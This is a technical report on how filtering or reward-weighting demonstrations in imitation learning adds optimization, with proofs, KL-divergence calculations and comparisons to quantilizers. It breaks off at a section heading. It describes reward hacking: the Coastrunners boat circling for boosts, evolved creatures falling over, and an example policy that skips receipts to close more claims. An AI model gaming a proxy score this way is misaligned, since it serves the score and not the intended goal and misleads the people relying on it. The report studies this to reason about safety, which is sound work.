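# Outcome-filtered and reward-weighted imitation: how much optimization the selection of demonstrations adds

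## What it means to imitate only the demonstrations that went well

Imitation learning methods train an AI system to do a task by copying recordings of someone else doing it, such as a video game player's moves, the motions of a robot arm or the answers people wrote to a set of questions. Developers often discard the attempts that turned out badly or give the good ones more weight. Doing either is a kind of optimization as well as a way to clean the data, because it pushes the system toward whatever score the developer used to tell good attempts from bad. How hard it pushes depends on the selection rule.

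### Behavior cloning

The demonstrator is the person or system the developer wants to copy. A trajectory is one recorded attempt, from the first situation to the last, and a step is one action within it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation.

Behavior cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from recordings, is supervised training in which the policy learns to predict the recorded actions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which trains agents on recorded games of StarCraft II, defines the loss (the number that training minimizes) for a game as the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the player's actual action, summed over every step. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The paper compares this to training a language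 model, and the comparison is close because a language model trained on human text is in effect a behavior clone of people writing.

Probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so a policy that picks the demonstrator's action 99% of the time at every step will reproduce a given run of 100 actions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product of the policy's probability for each action and the probability of how the world responds to it. Training changes only the policy's factors. For a language model, the world's factors all equal 1, because the next situation is always the text so far plus the new word.

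The base distribution is the distribution of behavior before anyone selects by outcome. The behavior can be that of the people themselves or of a model that already copies them. Qin and Springenberg allow for both and call the base distribution the "reference policy".

Suppose 50 people process expense claims on a computer. Each person records 20 attempts at the job, and each attempt lasts 100 steps, where a step is a click or a typed entry. That gives 1,000 trajectories and 100,000 steps. A program ranks the attempts by how many claims the person closed, and a developer keeps the best tenth, which is 100 trajectories and 10,000 steps. The developer then runs behavior cloning on only those trajectories.

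### Dropping, weighting and choosing

This developer used an outcome filter, a rule that keeps or discards demonstrations according to a score of how they turned out. It was a top-fraction filter, which keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the data, here with q = 0.1. Other filters keep every demonstration that reaches a set score. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes one as a baseline for robot control, in which the robot's policy makes 30 attempts at each simulated task and then trains further on its own successes. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, one agent first clones the whole dataset and then continues training on top-tier games at a lower learning rate, because filtering from the start leaves fewer games to learn from, which hurts the agent in unfamiliar situations.

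A developer can also keep every trajectory and change how much each one counts. In reward-weighted regression, each trajectory counts in proportion to some function of its reward. If that function is the reward itself, three trajectories that score 1, 2 and 7 make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the training signal. A pass-or-fail filter is the case where every weight is one or zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows this for language models, where deleting trajectories with negative reward amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Qin and Springenberg also describe a method between filtering and weighting by reward, which uses several pass marks and counts a trajectory three times if it clears three of them.

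Exponential weighting, a common choice of function, multiplies each behavior's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller constant β favors high-reward behaviors more strongly. If the rewards of two behaviors differ by one point, the probability of the better one relative to the other increases by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

Developers can also select from the outputs of an existing model. In best-of-n, the developer draws n samples from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, without any retraining. With n = 10, the chosen sample has a 65% chance of being in the top tenth of what the model produces. In expert iteration, the developer fine-tunes the model on its high-scoring outputs and repeats the cycle. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses roughly this method to train an agent that operates a computer. Each round adds newly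 verified trajectories to the training set, but fine-tuning restarts from the same base model every time to guard against drift.

### The score and what the score is for

All these rules need a score for selecting demonstrations. This score is called the proxy reward, and it is rarely the same as the true reward, which is what the developers want.

In the claims office, the proxy is the number of claims closed. Suppose a careful worker opens every receipt and closes 25 claims correctly in 100 steps. Another worker skips the receipts and closes 40, of which 12 are wrong. If each wrong decision costs the firm as much as three closed claims are worth, the true rewards are 25 and 4, but the second worker scores higher on the proxy, 40 to 25. Scoring well on the proxy without doing what was wanted is called reward hacking, and people can do it too.

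Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the sum of an explicit part, which the designer specifies, and an implicit part, which the designer leaves out. For the worker who skips receipts, the implicit part is −36. In one of Carey's examples from machine learning, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners kept moving in a small circle to hit the same boost and never finished the race. In another, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed.

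### Measuring how far selection moves the copy

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attempts skip the receipts. Skipping saves time, so these attempts rank well, but workers vary in speed, so the filter also keeps some attempts that don't skip. Say 60 of the best 100 attempts skip the receipts.

| Method | Share of all 1,000 attempts | Share of the best 100 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens receipts | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
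| Skips receipts | 20% | 60% | 3 |

The density ratio is the probability of a behavior after selection divided by its probability before. It is 3 for skipping receipts and 1/2 for opening them.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns such ratios into one number for the whole distribution. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over behavior after selection. Here that is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the office's filter has moved the mix of methods by 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits. The divergence is zero only when selection changes nothing. It is not symmetric, and averaging the logarithm of the inverted ratio over the original behavior gives 0.33 nats. It also depends on how finely one describes behavior. This example distinguishes only two methods, and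 the same filter produces a larger figure over whole trajectories.

The support of a distribution is the set of behaviors to which it gives positive probability. If nobody in the office ever deletes the claims database, deletion lies outside the support of their behavior, and reweighting their attempts can't bring it in, because any multiple of zero is zero. The workers' support is wider than that of the recordings, since something they do once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 recorded attempts. A trained network can also give a little probability to actions that no recording contains. Qin and Springenberg's mathematics depends on the assumption that the trained policy stays within the support of the reference policy.

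### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to fall between copying and maximizing. It draws at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution, ranked by a score. MIRI's announcement of the idea, *New paper* (2015), contrasts it with an agent told to make money on the stock market, which will maximize its profits even if that crashes the market. A quantilizer whose base distribution is human trading would instead pick at random among the better things human traders do.

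The fraction q controls how strongly the agent optimizes. At q = 1 the agent only imitates, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action in the support. In the claims office, setting q = 0.1 raises the probability of each of the best 100 attempts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This is a density ratio of 10, and no behavior can have a higher one. In general the ratio is at most 1/q, and Taylor's limit on the expected cost of a quantilizer depends on this bound.

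Carey builds quantilizers the same way the office developer builds a filtered copy, by ranking human demonstrations by the proxy reward and running behavior cloning on the top fraction. A filtered copy is therefore approximately a quantilizer. Carey points out that the developer has only a sample from the base distribution and that the cloned network only approximates the attempts it learned from. The ranking also differs, because Taylor's agent ranks actions by their expected score, while an outcome filter ranks attempts by what happened, which depends partly on luck. A worker who drew a batch of easy claims can therefore get through the filter alongside one who was good at the job.

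One can also quantilize without filtering any data. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests training a generative model on human actions, sampling from it several times and returning the best sample, which is best-of-n sampling. But the post argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

### Between copying and maximizing

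Copying people seems safe because people rarely do catastrophic things. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. Maximizing a flawed score, by contrast, seems dangerous. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward that departs even rarely from the designers' true utility can lead an agent that learns from it into very bad situations.

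Those arguments concern the two ends of Taylor's dial, and the developer in the claims office is somewhere between them. For purposes of safety, is a system trained on the best tenth of the attempts still a copy of 50 office workers, or is it better to think of it as a maximizer of closed claims that started from human habits?

A middle course between plain copying and maximizing has a clear appeal. *when to use quantilization*, another forum post, observes that selection is worthwhile when some actions are fairly common among the demonstrators and also score much better than their average, because a developer can then gain a lot while discarding little. But the office example suggests that the same filter may be close to maximizing for one kind of harm and close to plain copying for another. Skipping receipts is a common fault that scores well on the proxy, and a single pass of the filter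 turned it from a minority habit into the usual one. Deleting the database appears in none of the 1,000 recordings, so ranking them cannot add it.

We can't tell which from the developer's training program. It opens a folder of 100 recordings and lowers the behavior-cloning loss on them, and its code would be the same if the folder held all 1,000. The count of closed claims is used only in the earlier ranking, which may have been done by a separate script or by staff told to delete the runs that went badly.

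Published methods are similar. *Agent Q* (2024) describes fine-tuning a language model on samples that a reward model or an automatic verifier has accepted. The loss is the standard sum of negative log probabilities, with no term for reward. It also has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so that movement has to be controlled by limiting the number of training rounds. Qin and Springenberg consider the unchanged loss one advantage of training on filtered data, and they treat the filter itself as the reward, which is 1 for every trajectory that passes and 0 for every other. In the office example, 100 attempts get a reward of 1 and 900 get 0, and cloning the 100 maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward.

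*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes reinforcement learning, or training a system to maximize reward, as alternating between finding good data and running supervised learning on it. By that account, the office developer has done one round of reinforcement learning, and the optimization is in the step that finds the data.

The usual labels can also hide this selection for success. *CUA-Master* calls its rounds of training on verified trajectories "supervised fine-tuning" and reserves "reinforcement learning" for a later stage, where rewards come from checking each task's outcome. Both stages favor attempts that pass a check, but someone auditing the system for reinforcement learning by name would find only the later one.

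This report covers the evidence on how much this selection matters, first from proofs, then from controlled experiments and deployed systems, and ends with the argument that imitating people is safe.

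## Proofs that filtered and weighted imitation maximize a reward

Ranking the attempts and then cloning the best ones solves a reinforcement learning problem, and we can prove this with a few lines of algebra. We can also use the algebra to identify the reward being maximized and the penalty that keeps the imitator close to the original demonstrators. The equivalence is exact only under certain conditions, most of which don't hold in real training.

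### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Write b(x) for the base probability of a trajectory x, p(x) for its probability under the new policy and r(x) for its reward. The developer wants the p that maximizes

E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p‖b),

where E_p is the average over trajectories drawn from p. The constant β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. The solution is

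p*(x) = b(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exponential weighting. To prove that nothing does better, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β log(p*(x)/b(x)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and the terms in b cancel:

E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p‖b) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The term β log Z doesn't depend on p. The divergence from p* is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best choice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related result in which the objective adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. This is equivalent to starting from a base that gives every trajectory the same probability.

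In the claims office, suppose that attempts that open receipts each close 25 claims, attempts that skip them each close 40, and the penalty is 15 claims per nat. Exponential weighting then multiplies the odds of skipping by exp(15/15), or 2.7, which raises the share of attempts that skip receipts from 20% to 40%. The average number of claims closed rises from 28 to 31.1, and subtracting the penalty of 1.6 leaves a net score of 29.4. A policy that always skips closes 40 claims but has a penalty of 24.1, which leaves 15.9. With this penalty, the best policy skips receipts twice as often as the workers did.

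### Why cloning gets there too

Exponentially weighted cloning maximizes E_b[exp(r(x)/β) log p(x)], the average log probability of trajectories from the base distribution b, with each trajectory weighted by exp(r(x)/β). By the definition of p*, b(x) exp(r(x)/β) = Z p*(x), so this objective equals Z E_p*[log p(x)]. Maximizing it is therefore the same as behavior cloning on data drawn from p*. The average log probability is highest when the model matches the distribution that produced the data, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, weighted cloning produces exactly p*.

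The training code contains no KL penalty, yet its result maximizes an objective that includes one. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that many reinforcement learning algorithms have this form, applying a cloning loss to data tilted toward better actions.

Filtering has a similar proof. Let s be the share of the base distribution that passes the filter. Cloning the attempts that passed fits the distribution b₊, which equals b(x)/s for trajectories that pass and zero for the rest. Now take any other policy p that always passes. On every trajectory it produces, b(x) = s b₊(x), and therefore

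KL(p‖b) = KL(p‖b₊) + log(1/s).

The last term is the same for every such policy, so the divergence is smallest when p = b₊. Conditioning on success therefore gives the distribution that, by this measure, is closest to the demonstrators' behavior among those that always succeed. In the office example, the only change is the removal of 900 attempts, and the remaining 100 keep their relative frequencies.

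A filter is also a limiting case of exponential weighting, with a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes and 0 for each that fails. At β = 1, exponential weighting raises the office's pass rate from 10% to 23%. At β = 0.1 the rate is 99.96%, and as β shrinks to zero the result approaches b₊. A filter therefore maximizes its own pass-or-fail score, even though it looks mild because it leaves the good demonstrations alone. The KL term only determines which of the policies with a perfect score is selected.

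### The lower bound

Qin and Springenberg reach the connection by another route, which also applies when the policy can't reproduce the filtered distribution exactly. They start from the expected reward J(p) = E_p[R(x)] and rewrite it as an average over the base distribution:

J(p) = E_b[(p(x)/b(x)) R(x)].

This step needs the assumption about support, since an average over b misses anything that b never does. The inequality y ≥ 1 + log y holds for every positive number y, with equality only at y = 1. Applying it to the ratio p(x)/b(x), with rewards that are never negative, gives

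J(p) ≥ E_b[R(x) log p(x)] + a constant,

where the constant doesn't depend on p. If R is the reward itself, the right-hand side is the objective of reward-weighted regression. With the pass-or-fail reward, it is the objective of cloning on filtered data, apart from a fixed scale.

The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the base. Before training, every ratio is 1 and both sides of the bound equal 0.10 in the office example. A perfect clone of the best tenth makes each surviving attempt ten times as likely, but the bound replaces that 10 with 1 + log 10, or about 3.3. This gives a bound of 0.33, although the true pass rate is 1 if an attempt's content determines whether it passes.

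Qin and Springenberg illustrate a different consequence with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the right lever gives it on every pull. Someone who picks at random succeeds 75% of the time, and a third of those successes come from the left lever. A clone trained on the successes therefore pulls left a third of the time and succeeds about 83% of the time. This is consistent with the proof for filters, because the distribution that always succeeds covers pairs of a lever and a reward, and the clone controls only the lever.

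Qin and Springenberg give more weight during training to trajectories the current policy has come to favor, which keeps the bound tighter. In the lever example, the policy ends up always pulling right. Without some limit, the weights can grow until a few trajectories dominate, so they clip or smooth the weights. They also fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. It solved 66.7% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain cloning on the same examples, a difference of three problems.

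### Repeating the step

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1997 paper *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* connected reward weighting to a standard statistical method. Expectation-maximization fits a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between inferring the likely hidden values under the current model and refitting the model to them. To apply it to reinforcement learning, one treats reward as proportional to the probability of a success event. The expectation step then infers which trajectories the current policy probably took, given success. This amounts to reweighting the policy's own trajectories by reward, and the maximization step trains the policy to imitate the reweighted trajectories.

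Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal brought the idea to robot control in 2007 under the name reward-weighted regression. According to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021), Peters and Schaal's version handled only tasks where the reward immediately follows each action. Other researchers extended it to whole episodes, and in 2019 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues adapted it to deep neural networks and to data from older policies.

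The lower bound explains why repetition works. At the start of each round, the developer collects new trajectories from the current policy and uses that policy as the base, which makes the bound equal to the true expected reward at the starting point. Cloning then raises the bound, and the true reward can't be below it, so the reward can't fall from one round to the next.

Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to an optimal policy under strong conditions: all rewards are positive, the initial policy gives every action some probability, and the policy can represent any distribution. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by Q/V, where Q is the expected return after taking that action and V is the average expected return in that situation. An action whose expected return is 20% above average therefore becomes 20% more likely. With finitely many situations and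 actions, the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically. In the two-lever example, each round doubles the odds of pulling right, so ten rounds raise them from even to 1,024 to 1.

The proof applies to weights proportional to reward. Štrupl and colleagues show that exponential weights can lead to the wrong policy when outcomes are random, which contradicts a claim in Peters and Schaal's paper. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0, for an average of 2/3. If each outcome is weighted by 3 to the power of its reward, the safe action gets an average weight of 3 and the gamble gets 3.67. If the policy initially chooses each action half the time, one round of weighted cloning raises the gamble's probability to 55% and lowers the average reward from 0.833 to 0.817. The KL-regularized solution for a policy that controls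 only its actions uses the exponential of each action's expected reward. Weighting individual recordings instead uses the average of the exponentials, which favors actions with more variable rewards.

### The problem that imitating success solves

Most filtered imitation stops after one round, and Russo asks what that round optimizes when outcomes depend partly on chance. He studies the exact success-conditioned policy, which takes each action in a given situation as often as the demonstrator did there on attempts that succeeded. By Bayes' rule, its probability of taking an action is the demonstrator's probability times Q/V, where Q and V are now probabilities of success. Štrupl and colleagues derive the same update.

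Russo proves that this policy solves a trust-region problem, which is to find the largest improvement within a set distance of the old policy. Improvement is measured by a first-order estimate of the gain in success, which adds up how much better the new policy's actions are than the old policy's over the situations the old policy visits. Distance is measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the old policy's actions. The limit applies to the sum of these divergences over situations, weighted by how often successful attempts visit each one.

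The algorithms that Russo compares it with, such as TRPO and PPO, need someone to choose the limit. Here the data determines the limit, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance in the probability of success across the demonstrator's choices of action, divided by the square of the average probability. It is zero if the choice of action makes no difference, or if the demonstrator always does the same thing.

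Russo's main identity is that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- the relative gain in success from switching to the new policy for one step
- the χ² divergence between the new and old policies
- the action-influence.

In the lever example, the success rate rises from 3/4 to 5/6, a relative gain of 1/9. The density ratios are 2/3 for the left lever and 4/3 for the right, so each differs from 1 by 1/3, and the mean squared difference is 1/9. The levers' success rates, 1/2 and 1, have a standard deviation of 1/4 and a mean of 3/4. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1/3, and its square is also 1/9.

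Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the probability of success, but it may barely raise it. In one of Russo's examples, two levers succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a demonstrator who picks evenly succeeds 50% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the rate to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to always choosing the better lever. This failure is visible because the policy barely changes. A developer can also estimate the χ² divergence by running the old and new models on successful recordings, without making new attempts or scoring anything. They could use the same measurement to assess how much optimization a filter added.

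Russo calls success conditioning a conservative method, partly because a χ² limit tightly restricts how often the new policy can take actions that were rare under the base policy. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, a policy within one nat of KL(new‖base) could take it up to about 9.5% of the time. With a χ² limit of 1, the maximum is about 0.1%.

Success conditioning is conservative where single choices matter little, but the limit can be well above 1 where actions settle the outcome. If each whole attempt in the office is treated as a single action that either makes the top tenth or doesn't, the action-influence is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and one exact round raises the pass rate by 900%, from 10% to 100%. The same thing happens in a language model whose answers go to a checker with fixed verdicts. Each token's probability is multiplied by Q/V, and because the text determines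 what comes next, Q for one token is V for the next. The factors cancel along the answer, so the probability of every wrong answer falls to zero and that of every right answer is multiplied by the same constant. One perfect round would therefore take the model to 100% on any prompt where it had any chance of passing.

### Return thresholds and the wrong score

Russo's theorem requires each attempt to either succeed or fail, but many tasks give a graded return. Russo first describes a conversion that keeps the original objective. It scales the return to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its scaled return. On average, this is the same as weighting attempts by their return, and all the guarantees carry over.

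Developers more often set a threshold and count everything above it as success. A top-fraction filter does nearly the same thing. Russo proves that the one-step gain in true return from such a rule, divided by the gain from the faithful conversion, equals

√(action-influence under the threshold / action-influence under the faithful labels) × correlation,

where the correlation is between how good each action is by the threshold and how good it is by true return. A threshold can sharpen the differences between actions and so beat the faithful method. It can also reward the wrong ones.

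Russo's example has 100 levers and a demonstrator who picks each equally often. One special lever pays close to 0.9 on nearly every pull. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.9, the special lever passes 58% of the time and a typical ordinary lever about 20%, so filtering helps. At 0.99, the special lever passes only 1.5% of the time and an ordinary lever about 6%. The filter now favors the ordinary levers, so performance falls below that of the unfiltered demonstrator.

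The formula also covers proxies that are wrong for other reasons. In the office example, 30% of the attempts that skip receipts score in the top tenth, compared with 5% of those that open them. Once wrong decisions count, the average true reward is 25 for opening receipts and 4 for skipping them. The correlation is −1 because there are only two methods and the two scores rank them in opposite order. The filter improves the pass rate exactly as the theorem predicts, but it lowers the average true reward from 20.8 to 12.4. Russo's guarantee that performance can't get worse applies to the score that defines success, and to the true reward only insofar as both rank actions the same way.

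### Where the equivalence weakens

KL-penalized reinforcement learning and weighted cloning have the same target, p*, but minimize the KL divergence in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(p‖p*), as the identity at the start of this section shows, while cloning minimizes KL(p*‖p). Swamy and colleagues call the divergence with the trained policy first "reverse", while Russo calls KL(new‖base) "forward", so the formulas are more reliable than the names.

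The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference if the model can represent p*, because both divergences are zero when the policy equals p*, but it can matter a lot for a more limited model. Suppose a robot's successful attempts pass a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and its policy can represent only one steering angle plus some noise. Cloning heavily penalizes a policy that gives any successful attempt a very low probability, so the trained policy uses the average angle and steers toward the pillar. Minimizing KL(p‖p*) penalizes the policy for doing things that successful attempts didn't do, so the trained policy passes on one side.

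This also affects how firmly the demonstrators' support constrains the result. KL(p‖b) is infinite if the policy gives any probability to something the base never does, but the cloning loss doesn't impose an infinite penalty for this. A clone that spreads 0.1% of its probability over behavior nobody recorded raises its loss by only about 0.001 nats, which would barely be noticeable in training.

Finite data widens the gap. The proofs assume unlimited trajectories, but the office developer has only 100 after filtering, and exponential weighting can reduce the effective number further. At β = 1, an attempt that closes 45 claims counts 148 times as much as one that closes 40, so a handful of fast workers would determine the result. Russo shows that if an imperfectly fitted clone's loss on whole successful trajectories exceeds the best possible loss by Δ nats, its success rate differs from that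 of the exact policy by at most √(MΔ/2). The factor M reflects the mismatch between the situations in successful recordings and those that arise when the policy runs, and it equals 1 for language models. In that case, an excess loss of 0.0002 nats per step over 100 steps gives a bound of 10 percentage points, while 0.01 nats per step gives 71 points, which is almost no guarantee.

### Why fresh samples still help

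One pass of filtering also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in where the data comes from. Russo shows that if training starts from the base policy, the first gradient step of filtered cloning points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of rewarded actions, but is 1/s times as long. After that step, REINFORCE collects new attempts from the changed policy, while filtered cloning keeps fitting the old ones. If the developer resampled and filtered again after every step, the two algorithms would be the same apart from step size.

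It isn't obvious that new samples should help. Swamy and colleagues study models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. An offline method fits the policy directly to those pairs, while an online method first fits a reward model to them, then samples from the policy and trains it on the reward model's scores. The reward model is fitted only to the pairs, so sampling can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum if the policies and reward models can express the same set of preferences and the optimization is exact.

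*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then compares the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts. To keep the comparison fair, both used the same training loss, DPO (direct preference optimization), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The online runs drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. A later version of the paper gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one.

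| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training beat offline training by about six points with the same starting model and number of gradient steps. A second pass of offline training brought the smaller model to only 52.2%. Nearly tripling the online training data with additional posts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the extra samples simply make the optimization easier.

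Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies. If this is right, online training's advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. When they limited summaries to two words, online training gained only about one point. When the score was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge could compute only by knowing that summary, it gained nothing. Both results fit the explanation, though they come from one kind of task and fairly small models.

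These experiments compare forms of DPO, so they don't measure how far filtered cloning falls short of reinforcement learning. They do show that methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce different results after training. Filtered cloning also discards the failures, a disadvantage the offline runs didn't have, because DPO learns from the rejected answer in each pair.

When the score comes from a program or from the world, fresh samples have a further advantage, because scoring them adds information that the recordings lack. The office developer makes only one pass and never scores the copy's own attempts. If the copy produces a faster way to close claims, legitimate or not, the filter can't reinforce it until someone runs the copy, ranks its attempts and trains again.

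## How many nats or bits each selection rule adds

Every selection rule moves the copy away from the demonstrators. The KL divergence measures this shift on average, over everything the selected distribution does, and the largest density ratio is the largest factor by which any behavior became more likely. We can calculate both from how the rule turns scores into probabilities.

These calculations cover one round of selection among whole attempts. Selecting at every step, or in several rounds, adds more divergence. The rules treat attempts with equal scores alike, so the density ratio depends only on the score, and calculating the divergence over scores gives the divergence over whole attempts.

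### Keeping the best fraction

A filter that keeps the best fraction q gives every surviving attempt the same density ratio, 1/q, so the divergence is ln(1/q) nats. For the office filter, with q = 0.1, the ratio is 10 and the divergence is 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. Discarding the worse half adds one bit, so keeping the best tenth takes a little more than three halvings.

The same filter changed the mix of methods by only 0.38 nats, because it mostly separates fast attempts from slow ones within each method.

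The divergence doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, but the gain in score does. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best tenth starts 1.28σ above the mean and averages 1.75σ above it.

Instead of filtering a dataset, a developer can sample from the same distribution by drawing from a model until an output reaches the threshold. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call this "rewind-and-repeat" in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and show how to estimate the divergence from the number of draws alone. If the first success comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), so a first success on the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats. Single estimates vary a lot, but their average is exactly ln(1/q).

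### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is easier to analyze using each score's rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. Before selection, ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, so their density is 1. The chance that all n draws rank below u is uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the selected density to the base density. With n = 10, this ratio is 0.02 at the median, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the top.

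The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, which equals ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 10, this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. Mroueh (2024) derives the same integral by a different method in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

More simply, the ratio can't exceed n because an attempt can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The same limit applies to any rule that returns one of n draws, whatever score it uses.

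Best-of-10 and the best-tenth filter therefore have the same largest ratio, but best-of-10 adds 0.9 nats less, because its winner sometimes comes from outside the best tenth. Its average gain is also lower, at 1.54σ. For large n the formula is close to ln n − 1, so each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds about 2.3 nats.

### Exponential weighting

Multiplying a normal distribution of scores by exp(score/β) slides the whole bell curve upward without changing its width. To see this, write μ for the mean and s for the score. The exponent of the weighted curve is

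−(s−μ)²/(2σ²) + s/β = −(s−μ−σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + a constant,

which describes a normal curve with its mean raised by σ²/β. Two normal curves with the same width and means a distance d apart have a divergence of d²/(2σ²), so here

KL = σ²/(2β²).

Setting β to 0.466σ gives 2.30 nats, the same as keeping the best tenth, and raises the mean score by 2.15σ.

The density ratio at a score z standard deviations above the mean is exp(zσ/β − σ²/(2β²)), which has no upper limit. At β = 0.466σ, an attempt four standard deviations above the mean becomes about 530 times more likely, and one five standard deviations above becomes about 4,600 times more likely. A bounded score limits the ratio, to at most exp(1/β) if scores run from 0 to 1. This limit is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

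β alone is a poor guide to the divergence, which also depends on the spread and shape of the score distribution. Doubling the spread at a fixed β quadruples the divergence, whereas the divergence from a filter or best-of-n depends only on how the attempts rank. With a pass-or-fail score and β = 0.1, exponential weighting adds about 2.30 nats if a tenth of attempts pass and 0.69 if half do. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows the same pattern in an example with eight possible outputs, where the divergence was much larger when the high scores belonged to outputs that the base model rarely produces.

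Phan and colleagues also analyze an estimate that needs only the weights. It is the sum of wᵢ ln(N wᵢ), where N is the number of trajectories and wᵢ is trajectory i's share of the total weight. In the earlier example of three trajectories with 10%, 20% and 70% of the training signal, this gives 0.30 nats. For a filter that keeps 100 of 1,000 attempts, it gives ln 10, the correct value. On average, the estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It can also be far too low, because it can never exceed ln N.

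### The rules side by side

The gains in this table assume normally distributed scores, and the best-of-n rows assume that no two draws tie.

| Selection rule | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Largest density ratio | Gain in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best half | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.80σ |
| Keep the best tenth | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 | 1.75σ |
| Keep the best hundredth | 4.61 | 6.64 | 100 | 2.67σ |
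| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.56σ |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 10 | 1.54σ |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 3.31 | 26 | 1.98σ |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 100 | 2.51σ |
| Exponential, β = σ | 0.50 | 0.72 | none | 1.00σ |
| Exponential, β = 0.466σ | 2.30 | 3.32 | none | 2.15σ |
| Exponential, β = σ/3 | 4.50 | 6.49 | none | 3.00σ |

Of the three rows that add 2.30 nats, exponential weighting gains the most. Mroueh proves that if the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's, a policy can raise the mean score by at most σ√(2 KL). Exponential weighting of normal scores reaches this limit, so no other method could do better at the same divergence.

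The maximum density ratio rises with the gain in score, from 10 for the filter to 26 for best-of-26, and is unbounded for exponential weighting. A developer who wanted to cap the ratio at 10 would do best with the filter, because raising the best tenth to the cap and dropping everything else gains the most score.

The χ² divergence, which Russo used to measure success conditioning, is 9 for the filter, about 12 for best-of-26 and 99 for exponential weighting. It squares the ratios, which gives much more weight to the few attempts with extreme scores.

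### When the best-of-n formula is too high

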